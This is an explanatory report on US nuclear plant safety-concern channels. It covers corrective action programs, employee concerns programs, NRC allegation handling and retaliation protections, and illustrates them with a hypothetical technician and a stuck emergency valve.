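# Employee concerns programs and safety-conscious work environments in the US nuclear industry

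## What can a US nuclear worker do with a safety concern?

Workers at US nuclear power plants who have a safety concern can tell a supervisor, file a report in a plant-wide system, go to a company office outside their chain of command (usually called an employee concerns program), or contact the federal regulator. Federal law forbids employers to punish people for raising such concerns, and the regulator expects each company to maintain a safety-conscious work environment, meaning one where employees feel free to speak up.

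The regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian reactors. In January 2026 the country had 94 reactors at 55 operating plants, according to the agency's Office of the Inspector General (2026). The company that holds a plant's licence, called the licensee, is responsible for safety there even when contractors do the work. In its policy statement *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry to Raise Safety Concerns* (1996), the NRC warned that if a contractor punishes an employee for raising a concern, it will consider action against both the contractor and the licensee.

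Line management at a plant runs from a worker's supervisor up to the site's senior managers. The NRC also has resident inspectors there. The US Department of Labor hears claims from workers who lost a job or pay for speaking up, but it has no authority over reactor safety.

In a hypothetical case, a maintenance technician helps test a valve that must open in an emergency to let cooling water into the reactor. She sees it stick halfway before it opens. The next day she finds that the test record, signed by an engineer, shows a pass with no problems noted. The engineer may have known something she doesn't, or someone may have wanted the job closed before the weekend.

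### Where she can take it

A worker can start with her supervisor. The NRC asks workers to do this in Form 3, a notice that every licensee must post at the workplace, because the licensee is best placed to fix a problem quickly. The supervisor will know who raised the concern, and she has no guarantee that he or she will keep her name confidential or reply by a set date. The NRC's nonbinding *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) suggests that managers set time goals for replying based on the seriousness of the concern, and give updates along the way. If the supervisor dismisses the concern, some companies have an "open-door" policy that lets her take it to a more senior manager.

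A worker can file a condition report, which leaves a record that a conversation may not. Each report describes a single problem and goes into the corrective action program, the system the plant uses to record, rank, investigate and fix problems. If the report is about a stuck valve, someone at the plant then has to consider whether the valve can still do its job. According to the NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), the procedure its inspectors follow when they check these programs, one mark of a good program is that staff promptly tell the control room about any deficiency in a safety system. The operators can then take precautions well before anyone has worked out why the valve stuck.

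Who sees a worker's name on a condition report depends on how the plant has set up its system. NRC inspectors ask workers whether a supervisor must approve a report before it is entered, and whether that affects what people report. A supervisor with that power could hold back a report about his own crew. The inspectors also ask whether workers hear back about their reports. The NRC recommends that they do, and that workers who want to stay anonymous have some way to get the answer, but it leaves the timing to the company.

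A worker who would rather not go to her managers can use the employee concerns program. The NRC does not require companies to have one, and a very small licensee may not. The Commission supports these programs because, even in a generally good workplace, some people won't be comfortable going to the boss, and their concerns may be valid. The program's staff look into the concern and report back to the worker, in confidence if she asks. The 2005 guidance covers practical details such as hotlines, drop boxes and the location of the office, which workers should be able to find and enter without everyone noticing.

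Confidentiality has a practical limit, because the technical question must still reach people who can judge whether the valve works. If only three people stood beside the valve during the test, coworkers who hear a question about whether it stuck can infer that one of the three raised it. The NRC recommends giving the worker timely feedback, but the company sets any firm deadline.

A worker can also go to the NRC at any time, without anyone's permission. The agency expects that workers will normally tell their employer first or at the same time, but does not require it. In a draft of its 1996 policy, the Commission wrote that reporting to the NRC would not, except in limited situations, release employees from their duty to inform their employer. It cut the passage after commenters warned that it might deter people who feared retaliation.

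### What happens to a report at the NRC

The technician can speak to a resident inspector, call a hotline, or send a letter or email. Her report then becomes an allegation, which the NRC defines as an unverified claim of impropriety or inadequacy in the activities it regulates. The NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024), a directive that binds its staff, sets no minimum seriousness for a concern that fits this definition. Under the directive, staff take nothing "off the record", and whoever receives the concern should write it up and pass it to an allegation coordinator within five calendar days.

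If a worker has already filed a condition report and the issue is in the plant's corrective action program, the NRC does not treat it as an allegation unless she can explain why the plant has handled it badly, or will. If her report was about a stuck valve, for example, she would need to add something like "they closed my report without looking at it."

An Allegation Review Board of at least three NRC staff normally meets within 30 days. It assesses the concern's safety importance and decides who should look into it, such as an inspector or a technical reviewer. If the engineer may have falsified the test on purpose, the board brings in the agency's Office of Investigations, because a deliberate violation counts as wrongdoing.

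The board may also ask the plant to evaluate the concern. NRC policy is to request a written evaluation from the licensee whenever possible and appropriate, without naming the worker. Although this means the licensee investigates a complaint about itself, the agency reasons that the licensee has primary responsibility for safety and ready access to the people, equipment and documents involved. NRC staff should independently verify some of the licensee's answer. Except in urgent cases, the board generally does not ask the licensee if the details would identify the worker or if she is accusing the senior managers who would receive the request.

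Of the places a worker can take a concern, only the NRC publishes a timetable for responding. It normally sends her a letter within 30 days restating her concern, so she can correct any misunderstanding. She should then get an update at least every 180 days while the case is open. When the case closes, the NRC sends her a letter with its conclusion on each point. If she writes back to dispute a conclusion, the board meets again and the NRC normally replies within another 30 days.

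A worker who takes a concern to the NRC gets more protection for her name than she would with her supervisor, though less than she might assume. Only NRC staff who need her name for their work should learn it. The agency will neither confirm nor deny to the plant or the public that she came forward. But it may have to disclose her name to deal with an urgent safety threat, obey a court order, inform Congress, pursue a wrongdoing investigation or support an enforcement hearing. A worker who is still afraid can ask for confidential source status, a written agreement with tighter conditions on disclosure. The NRC does not grant this status routinely, and it also has exceptions.

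A worker can instead raise a concern with the NRC anonymously, but the NRC then cannot send her letters. Staff may agree on a code phrase with her so that she can call later for updates. If her number appears on caller ID, they are supposed to record it and tell her that they have it.

### When the technician is demoted

Suppose her manager moves her to a lower-grade job two months after she reports the valve test. A demotion is legally an adverse action, a harmful change to a worker's pay, terms, conditions or privileges of employment. Reporting a suspected violation to an employer or the NRC is protected activity under the law. If the manager demoted her at least partly because of her report, that is retaliation, termed discrimination in NRC rules. The manager will probably give another reason, and detailed rules determine who must prove what.

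She now has two places to complain, and they can do quite different things for her.

A worker who faces retaliation for raising a safety concern can file a written complaint with the Department of Labor's Occupational Safety and Health Administration under Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act. If the department finds that the employer retaliated, it can order the company to give the worker their job back, pay lost wages, compensate them for other harm and cover their legal costs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns workers that the process, including hearings and appeals, may take several years.

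The NRC can punish those responsible, but it can't restore the technician's old job or award her any money. It can issue a formal notice of violation, fine the company, or modify, suspend or revoke its licence. It can also refer a criminal case to the Department of Justice. Individuals who deliberately cause a violation may also face enforcement, and that could include the manager. The agency's aim is to protect the flow of information. In 1996 the Commission observed that workers may keep their own concerns to themselves when they believe a colleague has suffered for raising one.

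The NRC and the Department of Labor handle retaliation complaints separately. A worker who is demoted for raising a safety concern has 180 days from the demotion, or from the day she learned of it if that came first, to file with the Department of Labor. Complaining to the NRC does not extend this deadline. Neither does the mediation that the NRC offers as an alternative to an investigation once a worker has given facts that suggest retaliation. If a technician spends seven months in talks with her employer without filing with the Department of Labor, and the talks fail, she may no longer have a claim.

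If mediation succeeds, the NRC drops its own case, provided its lawyers find nothing in the agreement that restricts the worker's right to raise concerns. This suits someone who mainly wants her job back, but it also means nobody rules on whether the manager retaliated. The concern about the valve proceeds separately, whether or not mediation succeeds.

A worker who alleges retaliation cannot remain anonymous, because the NRC cannot investigate her case without naming her to the employer. A colleague cannot bring the complaint for her, because the NRC does not accept third-party claims of discrimination as allegations.

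### A safety-conscious work environment and a safety culture

These arrangements are of little use if workers are too afraid to use them, so the NRC looks at the workplace as well as at individual cases. In its 2005 guidance, the agency defines a safety-conscious work environment (SCWE, pronounced "skwee") as one where workers feel able to raise safety problems with both their own managers and the NRC "without fear of retaliation". A plant does not meet this definition if workers talk openly to their managers but are afraid to be seen with an NRC inspector.

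Safety culture is broader than a safety-conscious work environment. It includes willingness to raise concerns, but also putting safety before production, following procedures and making cautious decisions. The Commission described it in 1989 as "the necessary full attention to safety matters". The NRC explained the difference in 2005 because people often used the two terms interchangeably.

The technician's plant could let her raise concerns freely and still put production ahead of safety, at least for a time. For example, her supervisor might thank her and she might keep her job, but managers might then put off the valve repair for two years to save money.

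She might not keep speaking up, however. The NRC accepts that people's willingness to report also depends on whether the company resolves their concerns. Its web page *Safety Conscious Work Environment* therefore uses a fuller description, which also requires managers to review concerns promptly, give them the right priority and resolve them with timely feedback. The plant with the neglected valve fails by that standard too. The short definition is still useful because it separates fear of reporting from the belief that reporting is futile, and these problems need different remedies. Inspectors have to watch for both, as well as for more ordinary reasons for silence, such as a crew that already works too much overtime and doesn't want to create more work.

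The NRC uses the term "chilled work environment" when reluctance to raise safety concerns spreads beyond one person to a shift, a department or a level of staff.

### Why the regulator needs workers to talk

The NRC tells workers that its inspectors see only "a sampling" of what goes on at a plant each day. That sample can be small. Under the version of the procedure for checking how plants find and fix their problems that took effect in September 2026, inspectors follow up seven to nine selected issues in depth at each site per year. They are allotted 90 to 110 hours for this, less than three weeks' work for one person. Every three years a team, generally of two, spends another 64 to 81 hours. Resident inspectors see more on their daily rounds, and most other inspections include some checking of problem reports. But the Commission estimated in 1996 that workers across the industry raised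 hundreds of concerns a day.

A bigger sample would not entirely solve the problem. An inspector who pulled the record of the valve test would find a pass and a signature, and only someone who was there would know that the valve stuck. Workers' reports can reveal problems that are missing from the records, though some reports will be trivial or mistaken, as the Commission acknowledged in 1996.

The NRC is cutting back some of its inspection work. NRC staff have proposed that inspectors complete the minimum number of samples in each procedure instead of the usual "nominal" number, though plants would still have to correct any violations that inspectors find. The Commission has approved changes that will mean fewer written findings of very low safety significance, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' note *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight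 Process* (2026), which also quotes the Commission on a shift of resources "from oversight to licensing". The NRC also planned a reorganisation for mid-2026 that would bring reactor inspection staff from headquarters and the four regions into a single office. Workers keep the same right to report, but an inspector who takes fewer samples is less likely to come across the valve test unprompted, so more depends on the technician reporting it.

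## How does everyday problem reporting at a plant work?

Nuclear plants handle most problems through their corrective action programs, without a dispute or NRC involvement. A worker starts the process by filing a condition report. Plants run these programs to comply with a federal regulation, Criterion XVI of Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50. Appendix B dates from 1970 and contains the quality assurance requirements for equipment and work that affect safety.

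Criterion XVI requires companies to promptly identify and correct every "condition adverse to quality", a term that includes failures, malfunctions and defective parts. If the condition is significant, they must also find its cause, act to "preclude repetition", and report the condition, its cause and the action taken to the appropriate managers. A plant can therefore repair a stuck valve without finding out why it stuck, unless the fault is significant.

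The criterion is three sentences long. It has no definition of "significant", no deadline in days and no mention of condition reports. Plants settle these details in their own procedures, so programs differ from site to site.

### From report to repair

If the technician from the earlier example files a report about her valve, she needs to say which valve it was, how far it opened, and how long it stayed that way, so that someone who wasn't there can understand the problem. The NRC counts it against a plant if reports repeatedly lack the detail operators need to make cautious decisions.

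The report goes to the control room before anyone ranks it. Operators there decide whether the valve can still do its job, which the industry calls an operability determination. If it can't, the plant's technical specifications, the operating limits in its licence, may require them to restore it within a fixed time or shut the reactor down. They might also take a temporary precaution, such as stationing someone who could open the valve by hand.

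A screening group then ranks the report. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, describes this step in *CAP Intelligent Advisor*, an account of software for these programs. The group's members come from several disciplines and sort reports that range from a cracked sidewalk to a potentially unsafe condition in the plant.

The rank determines how hard the plant looks for a cause. A significant condition usually gets a root cause analysis, a formal inquiry that may trace the problem to a bad maintenance instruction or a purchasing decision made years earlier. Lesser problems get a shorter evaluation or just a repair. Investigators may also check whether the same fault exists elsewhere, which is called the "extent of condition". If the valve stuck because a supplier changed a lubricant, every valve with that lubricant is suspect.

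Managers then assign the work. Many repairs move into the work control process, a separate system for scheduling maintenance. If the plant postpones or cancels a repair, the NRC expects someone to evaluate the delay and decide what precautions to take in the meantime. For a significant condition, the plant should track the action meant to prevent a recurrence until that action is complete, and later review whether it worked.

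Ranking a problem incorrectly can make the later steps ineffective. The Department of Energy (2020) found this when it reviewed the contractor at Savannah River, a government nuclear site in South Carolina that is not a power plant. Staff actively used the reporting system and did adequate cause analyses. But managers had ranked a number of significant issues too low, so the contractor never applied its more rigorous tools to them, and some nuclear safety problems recurred three times.

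### Why plants want thousands of minor reports

A program has a "low threshold" if staff report small problems without first deciding whether they matter. NEI says a typical US plant logs 10,000 or more new entries a year. Figures for named plants are harder to find. An NRC inspection report on the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania cites a condition report numbered CR-2020-16405. If Susquehanna numbers its reports in order from each January, its staff filed more than 16,000 in 2020, though it may number them differently.

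Plants want many reports partly because the person who sees a problem often can't judge its importance. A cleaner who notices a drip may not know that a safety cable is underneath it.

The other reason is trending, which means looking at many reports together. A valve that opens two seconds late may still be within its limits, and nobody would investigate it for long. Five such reports in six months, all on valves that the same crew serviced, suggest a problem with the crew's training or instructions. The NRC expects plants to catch these low-level trends, in people's work as well as in equipment, before they lead to more serious problems.

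For some issues, inspectors look back at least five years, because problems such as pipe erosion and aging electronics can take years to appear. The NRC strengthened its reviews of long-standing problems in 2003, after boric acid corroded the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Inspectors also watch for signs that a plant has become used to a defect. The plant may keep accepting worn equipment "as is", relax the criteria for passing a test, or issue the same work order repeatedly.

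A department that files few reports is a warning sign. Pumps wear out and people make mistakes everywhere, so a low count probably means that staff aren't writing problems down. The NRC tells its inspectors that a lack of self-identified issues in one group may point to a problem with the group's reporting threshold. But a small office with little equipment will also have less to report, so it helps to compare the department's reports with what inspectors find there themselves.

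Plants also have other ways to find problems, including the internal audits that Appendix B requires. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group often critical of the industry, followed ten plants from November 1996 to January 1998. Internal auditors had found none of the more than 200 problems reported in one year. Workers found some, NRC inspectors found others, and some were discovered when equipment broke. The study is old and provides little evidence about audits today, but it is a reason not to treat audits as a substitute for workers' reports.

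### A year of reports at an imaginary plant

The total in this example comes from NEI's figure for a typical plant. Every other number is invented to show how the arithmetic works.

| Rank | Reports in the year | What the plant does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Significant condition adverse to quality | 10 | Finds the root cause, acts to prevent a repeat, checks that the action worked |
| 2. Condition adverse to quality, cause unclear | 290 | Does a shorter cause evaluation, then repairs |
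| 3. Condition adverse to quality, cause plain | 3,700 | Repairs |
| 4. Everything else | 6,000 | Makes a minor fix, keeps the report as trend data, or does nothing |
| Total | 10,000 | |

Only 300 of the 10,000 reports (3%) lead to any formal search for a cause, but someone has to read every report to find them. That is 40 reports a day over 250 working days. If a group of six spends three minutes on each, screening alone takes 12 staff-hours a day. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) says manual review and screening is a heavy burden on staff at most utilities, and has published guidance on automating parts of it with machine learning.

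Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,500 open reports, receives 10,000 more, and closes 9,600. It ends the year with 1,900 open, so the backlog has grown by 400, or about 27%. How worrying this is depends on how the open reports are ranked. Reports of sidewalk cracks can wait, but even three overdue actions at rank 1 would be serious.

Staff can close a report without having fixed the problem. Suppose they fixed the problem before closing 6,720 of the 9,600 reports, or 70%. They closed another 960, or 10%, with no action because, for example, the report was a duplicate or an engineer judged the condition acceptable. They closed the remaining 1,920, or 20%, by passing the problem to a work order or some other process. In all, 30% of the reports had no completed fix when staff closed them.

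That isn't necessarily bad, since many of those problems needed no fix and others were on their way to being fixed. But if 1,200 of the transferred jobs are still waiting at the end of the year, the plant has 3,100 unresolved problems, and a manager who looks only at open condition reports will see 1,900 of them.

### How the NRC judges a program

Under the NRC procedure that took effect in September 2026, inspectors assess identification, evaluation and correction.

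| Test | What a good program does | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Staff report at a low threshold, and the plant spots trends early | Staff repeatedly know of problems and don't record them, or the NRC finds several trends that the plant missed |
| Evaluation | The plant ranks problems by their safety importance and investigates to match | Staff give a significant condition the wrong rank, or repeatedly do weak evaluations that miss the cause |
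| Correction | The plant makes timely repairs that solve the original problem | Staff repeatedly put off repairs without assessing the risk, or fail to notice that a completed repair didn't work |

Inspectors choose issues mainly by risk and do not have to apply every criterion to each one. For ordinary conditions, they generally look for repeated lapses before they criticise the program. For a significant condition, they may criticise it after a single lapse, such as the plant never entering the condition in the system or never evaluating its root cause.

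NRC inspectors now have less time for this. Under the previous procedure, which took effect in January 2024, the NRC sent a team every two years for about 250 hours, or roughly 125 hours a year. The current team inspection is smaller and averages about 24 hours a year. Inspectors now follow up more individual issues each year, which makes up for some of the loss, but the total for the two activities still falls from about 200 hours a year to about 125.

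The Commission ordered much of this change. *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, a presentation by NRC engineers Obadina and Siwy, quotes the Commission's direction to keep the team inspection but make it less frequent, cut the team from four members to two, and narrow the inspection to corrective action programs. Interviews about fear of retaliation became one of several optional topics for the yearly follow-ups.

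### How reporting breaks down

Some reports never get into the system. A supervisor who has to approve each entry may stop one to protect his crew, or because he thinks somebody has already reported the problem. Either way, the plant loses the trend data along with the report. Workers may also hold back if whoever reports a problem has to fix it.

At the federal research reactor at the NIST Center for Neutron Research (NCNR) in Maryland, staff had learned to see the corrective action program as "a paperwork exercise" at best and "a way for management to punish the workforce" at worst. NCNR (2023) acknowledged this in a presentation on rebuilding the program. An NRC confirmatory order, a binding record of agreed corrective actions, had required the rebuild after an incident there in February 2021.

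The research reactor's new program sorts problems into four ranks, with set triggers to limit subjective judgement. Its designers wanted to separate finding a problem from fixing it wherever possible. Early on, the number of entries threatened to overwhelm the system, and delays grew because staff lacked the training and resources to analyze causes. The strain was probably worse than it would be at a power plant, which has far more people, but any plant that invites reports faster than it can deal with them risks the same problems.

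Other problems get lost as they pass from one tracking system to another. The screening group might close the technician's report because a work order for the valve already exists. Months later, a planner sees that the valve passed its last test and cancels the work order. Neither record now shows an open problem, even though the valve still sticks. This is why the NRC wants an evaluation whenever a plant defers or cancels a repair, and a check that the final repair addresses the original condition.

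The technician might never hear about any of this. If she sees only that her report was closed, she could reasonably conclude that nobody read it. Next time she may tap the valve with a wrench until it opens and not report it. NRC inspectors ask workers whether filing a report is worth their time and whether they deal with problems informally instead. If a whole crew stops reporting, the drop in reports could look like an improvement in the equipment.

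### The industry's case for trimming

The industry argues that plants have put too many small problems through a process designed for serious ones. NEI's *Reduce Cumulative Impact from the Corrective Action Program*, a bulletin with a target date of December 2016, recommended that plants reserve the formal program for the most significant issues. Plants would handle the rest through other approved processes, with more room for managers' judgement.

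NEI developed the idea in a technical report, NEI 16-07, *Improving the Effectiveness of Issue Resolution to Enhance Safety and Efficiency*, and sent a draft to the NRC in May 2017. As the NRC understood it, NEI wanted to standardise these programs and make workers better at finding and fixing problems. The argument has some merit, because an engineer who spends the morning writing up a sidewalk crack has less time to check valves, and workers may stop reporting if the volume of reports delays the answers they get.

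NRC staff raised several objections in *Observations on the Nuclear Energy Institute's Draft Technical Report NEI 16-07* (2017). The draft would have let some conditions adverse to quality bypass the corrective action program and go into other processes. The staff warned that this could make adverse trends and growing backlogs harder for both plants and the NRC to see. If maintenance, engineering and security each hold a few reports about the same kind of valve, none of them may notice the pattern. The plant would also still have its duties under Appendix B for any problem it moved to another process.

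The staff also objected to how the draft treated causes. It called for a root cause analysis of a significant condition only if the risk was high and the cause was ambiguous or complex. The staff worried that plants would do too little analysis and leave the real cause in place. The draft would also have accepted measures that limited the consequences where preventing a repeat was impossible or impractical, although Criterion XVI requires companies to prevent a repeat.

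The objection applies most strongly to limiting which problems enter the system. A plant can collect all reports in one place and still spend less effort on minor ones. The Maryland reactor's designers decided that not every report needed a root cause analysis, but kept the threshold for reporting as low as they reasonably could. Using a single system also spares the technician from working out where her problem belongs.

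The NRC neither endorsed nor rejected the draft. The agency's September 2026 inspection procedure lists NEI 16-07 among the unendorsed industry documents that licensees may commit to follow in addition to binding regulations.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed a new quality assurance standard that licensees could adopt in place of Appendix B. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), the standard would use performance-based criteria and a graded approach to quality assurance for plant equipment. Plants that kept Appendix B would still have to meet Criterion XVI.

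## How does an employee concerns program work?

A corrective action program can only deal with problems that workers are willing to report through it. Employee concerns programs give workers another way to raise some of the rest. Utilities set up some early programs in the 1980s at plants still under construction. They had reason to want complaints early, because a safety allegation made just before a licensing decision could delay the plant's opening.

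### From construction sites to permanent offices

In 1983, while building the Fermi 2 reactor in Michigan, Detroit Edison noticed that many workers were taking allegations to the NRC or outside groups, so it started a program called SAFETEAM to hear them too. A. Bert Davis, an NRC regional official, explained the program to the agency's commissioners in July 1985, and the transcript was filed with his later memorandum *Draft Response to Senator Levin* (1987). Interviewers who were somewhat independent of the construction managers drew out workers' concerns. They passed allegations of wrongdoing to the nuclear security department and technical concerns to another group. The worker then got an answer, and some months later SAFETEAM asked whether it was satisfactory.

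In the first year of Detroit Edison's program, a fifth of the workers raised 1,300 concerns, according to the trade journal article *Speak up now, Detroit Edison tells nuclear project construction workers*. The company attributed 80% of them to rumour, and each took nearly 20 hours to check. Checking the rumours therefore took about 20,000 hours, equivalent to ten people working full time for a year. Detroit Edison still thought the program was worthwhile, because some concerns were valid and led to corrections, mostly on nuclear safety.

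By July 1985 SAFETEAM had received 459 safety-related concerns. Fewer than ten were still open, and NRC staff had found no hardware problems among them. The NRC had also received fewer allegations from Fermi 2 than from some other plants. Davis said either the program was working or the workers there had fewer concerns. NRC investigators also reviewed SAFETEAM. According to correspondence filed with Lieberman's *OI Review of Fermi Safeteam Program* (1985), the agency's regional staff concluded in December 1985 that no enforcement action was necessary, though they had not fully evaluated the company's promised improvements.

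The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, had a bigger problem at its Watts Bar plant in Tennessee. Since 1979, TVA workers had been able to take concerns to a Nuclear Safety Review Staff, which reported to TVA's general manager rather than the people running the plants. Only 45 employees did so in about five years, according to a presentation that Shell (1985), a TVA engineer, sent to the NRC. The review staff evaluated 42 of these cases and fully or partly substantiated 27.

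In April 1985 TVA was preparing to load fuel into the first Watts Bar reactor. The NRC and several members of Congress told TVA that workers were bringing them complaints about the plant's safety because they feared retaliation if they spoke to TVA officials. None of TVA's existing groups had enough people to hear everyone's concerns at short notice, so it hired a contractor, Quality Technology Company, to interview the workforce (TVA, 1987).

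The contractor was to interview about 5,000 people, according to the NRC's *Inspection of Watts Bar Nuclear Plant Employee Concerns Program* (1985). TVA had more than 5,800 written concerns filed before February 1986. TVA defined a concern as anything an employee thought unsafe, unjust, inefficient or inappropriate, so the total is not a count of safety defects. It is still an enormous increase on 45 people in five years. Part of the reason must be that the contractor asked everybody in private, while the review staff mostly waited for people to come forward.

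Quality Technology gave each concern a number, and only the worker and a few of the contractor's staff knew who had raised it. TVA could not see the files, and its 1986 evaluation of the program found no evidence that anyone had leaked a name. But the secrecy left investigators short of information. Many forms had few specifics, and an investigator with a question had to ask Quality Technology, which then had to find the worker. The NRC had warned its inspectors that a report with identifying details removed might no longer represent the concern properly.

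Many workers also assumed that Quality Technology would investigate everything itself, and they felt betrayed when they found out that TVA managers were preparing answers. Their reaction is understandable, because they had told an outsider what they were afraid to tell their managers, and then got a reply written by those managers. TVA interviewed 48 workers for its evaluation, and only 23% understood what the contractor did or how they would get an answer, although 78% did not question its ability or professionalism. The sample is small, and 35 of the 48 spoke in groups, where people may be less candid.

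TVA soon had too many concerns to answer individually, so it set up a task group to investigate the backlog by subject. As a result, some workers who expected a personal reply had to wait for a published report. A permanent employee concerns program began taking new cases in February 1986. It encouraged workers to raise concerns with their supervisors first, promised confidentiality to anyone who asked for it, and told workers that management would be involved in the investigation.

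### What the NRC found in 1993

In 1993, NRC inspectors asked a standard set of questions about concerns programs at 72 power plant sites and 12 fuel facilities. They found programs at 63 of the plant sites and 10 of the fuel facilities. A review team at the NRC (1994) published the results in a report on how the agency protected people who made allegations.

More than 85% of the programs at power plants had formal procedures, and almost all accepted concerns from contractors' employees as well as the plant's own. About three-quarters were reportedly independent of line management, and a third of these used outside consultants at least occasionally. When the person who raised a concern was known, almost all the plants told them the outcome. But fewer than a quarter rewarded good ideas, publicised how they had resolved valid concerns, or distributed their responses to anonymous concerns, so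 at most plants someone who reported anonymously might never have learned the outcome.

The survey recorded whether a program had certain features, not whether anyone trusted it. The team also invited public comments, and most of the employees who replied reported bad experiences with these programs or thought poorly of them. People with a grievance are more likely to write in, so the comments don't show how common such experiences were, but they do show how a program that looks independent can fail. Some offices received concerns independently and then automatically sent them to line management for investigation. Some workers got their answer as an impersonal computer printout. Others said that staff had questioned their credibility or taped their interviews.

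The review team concluded that a program's success depended mainly on how employees saw it. Good procedures and ample funding would achieve little if workers believed managers secretly opposed the program. Partly for this reason, the team advised against making programs compulsory.

National figures on the programs' results were also missing. When NRC staff compared the number of allegations from different plants, they had no comparable figures for how many issues the companies' own programs had received and resolved (NRC, 1997).

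TVA's evaluators and the NRC's team also disagreed somewhat about whether a good plant needs such a program. TVA's evaluators thought a concerns program succeeds only when workers trust their managers again and no longer need it. The NRC's team thought a plant with an excellent record might not need a formal program, but that every major licensee should keep a defined way for workers to raise concerns outside line management. Detroit Edison had chosen something in between. In 1988, with Fermi 2 operating, it phased out SAFETEAM and gave the job to an ombudsman, a change Sylvia (1988) reported to the NRC in *SAFETEAM Program*.

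### A case from start to finish

Suppose the technician from the earlier example doesn't want to tell her supervisor about the stuck valve, because he is a close friend of the engineer who signed the test record. She goes to the concerns office instead.

No NRC rule sets out what the office must do next, but two documents describe the process fairly fully. One is a 1997 NRC procedure for inspecting these programs, which lists features that inspectors were not to enforce. The other is a 2001 order that binds the Department of Energy's own sites, but not commercial plants. *Affidavit of Julie A. Goeckner* (Goeckner, 2005) includes both as attachments. Goeckner had managed the department's concerns program at the Hanford nuclear site in Washington state, and was arguing against releasing the files of a similar program for the proposed Yucca Mountain waste repository.

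The office first writes the concern down. NRC inspectors checked that staff formally documented every safety concern and did not just settle it over the phone. Specific details help the investigator. An anonymous letter in 1985 alleged that the emergency diesel generators at TVA's Browns Ferry plant had inadequate margins. TVA's *Employee Concern Assignment Request* marked it as a nuclear safety matter and added that the writer had no further information. Another worker alleged that an uncertified welder had worked on instrument lines, and gave the type of line, the buildings and the years. The investigator, Kemp, could therefore go straight to the welder's qualification records, according to *ERT Investigation Report*. For the same reason, the technician should give the valve's number and the date of the test, even though both make her easier to identify.

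In a form that workers signed, the Yucca Mountain program promised to keep their identities confidential as far as the law allowed. Program staff could tell senior executives that a concern existed, but they needed the worker's permission to say who had raised it. They also promised to warn her if they could no longer protect her identity. She lost the protection if she did something likely to reveal herself, or if she had committed misconduct connected to the concern. If her employer proposed to punish her, the program's manager could discuss the concern with the employer to find out whether it was the reason for the punishment. The form also said that the program advocated for resolving the concern, not for her or her employer.

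Staff must then decide whether the concern can wait. Under the Department of Energy's order, they must immediately report an imminent danger or other serious condition to a responsible line manager or safety office. The NRC advises giving a concern the same checks on whether equipment still works that it would get in the corrective action program. At Fermi 2, SAFETEAM staff had to notify the shift supervisor at once if a concern involved a breach of the plant's technical specifications. The technician's report about the valve should therefore reach the control room well before anyone investigates the engineer.

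The concerns office can refer a safety problem to the corrective action program without identifying the employee who raised it. For example, staff could report that a valve may not open fully without mentioning that someone saw it stick during Tuesday's test. The corrective action program then handles the valve, while the concerns office handles the employee's allegation of a false record. Criterion XVI, the federal rule on correcting problems, still applies to safety problems raised through the concerns office, so the plant can't use confidentiality as a reason to ignore the valve.

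The office also has to choose an investigator. The Department of Energy requires someone from outside the immediate supervisor's organisation, unless the worker agrees otherwise, and rules out anyone with a conflict of interest. Clear rules are useful because, according to the NRC's procedure, workers may otherwise get an answer from the same people they disagreed with. For example, if the engineer's department investigates the test record, the technician may learn only that the engineer stands by it.

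This is harder when the concern is about the people who normally investigate. Under SAFETEAM's revised rules, allegations of wrongdoing normally went to the security department, but another agency took those about security. Public safety issues normally went to quality assurance, the department that checks the plant's work, but the director of licensing heard about any that involved quality assurance.

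The investigator then reaches a finding, which can be more complicated than whether the concern was right or wrong. TVA's task group used five classes of findings after the Watts Bar interviews. The examples here are invented.

| Class | Finding | What it might mean for the valve |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nobody can verify the claim | The valve opens normally in a retest and no other evidence exists |
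| B | The claim is accurate, but nothing needs correcting | The valve paused, but opened within its time limit |
| C | The problem is real, but someone was already correcting it | Maintenance had ordered a new part before she came in |
| D | The problem is real, and the investigation led to a correction | The plant repairs the valve and corrects the record |
| E | The investigator found a different problem | A second valve has a missing test record |

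Class A covers both false claims and true claims that are impossible to prove. A worker whose claim is put in this class may well feel that the office has called her a liar, so staff need to explain which facts they checked.

Under its procedure, the NRC looked for three kinds of feedback: an acknowledgement that sets out the concern, an update during the review, and the result. If the technician disagrees with the result, some programs let her appeal. The NRC suggests a formal process for differing professional opinions, or mediation. At Watts Bar, workers could return answers they thought inadequate. The contractor's staff estimated that workers returned fewer than 5% of answers, but they weren't necessarily satisfied with the rest. One worker who thought TVA had failed to address a concern refused to explain why, fearing retaliation and believing that TVA would never correct its report.

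The Department of Energy lets its programs close a case once they have identified the corrective action, a responsible office has accepted it and a formal system is tracking it, so the valve may still be broken when the case closes. The department also distinguishes referring a concern from transferring it. When staff refer a concern, another office investigates and reports back to them. When they transfer it, the new office deals with the worker directly, so the technician would have to reveal her identity to more people. She should ask which the program intends to do.

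### Choices in setting up a program

The industry has its own guide to these programs, NEI 97-05, which the Nuclear Energy Institute revised in January 2002, according to NRC (2004). NRC staff agreed that it contained important elements, but wanted guidance that would also cover other kinds of licensee and other ways of raising problems. NEI (2004) objected that companies already devoted substantial resources and management attention to the subject. Other commenters worried that detailed federal advice would turn into a checklist and discourage companies from doing better. The NRC issued its guidance in 2005 anyway, but made it clearer that companies could choose among the practices.

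A company first has to decide whom the office reports to. Most people who commented to the NRC in 1993 thought independence was critical and wanted the office to report to a senior corporate official. An office under the plant manager has a conflict of interest when a complaint is about that manager. But an office far from the plant may struggle to get repairs done, which is one reason the 2005 guidance recommends regular reports to senior management on the status of concerns.

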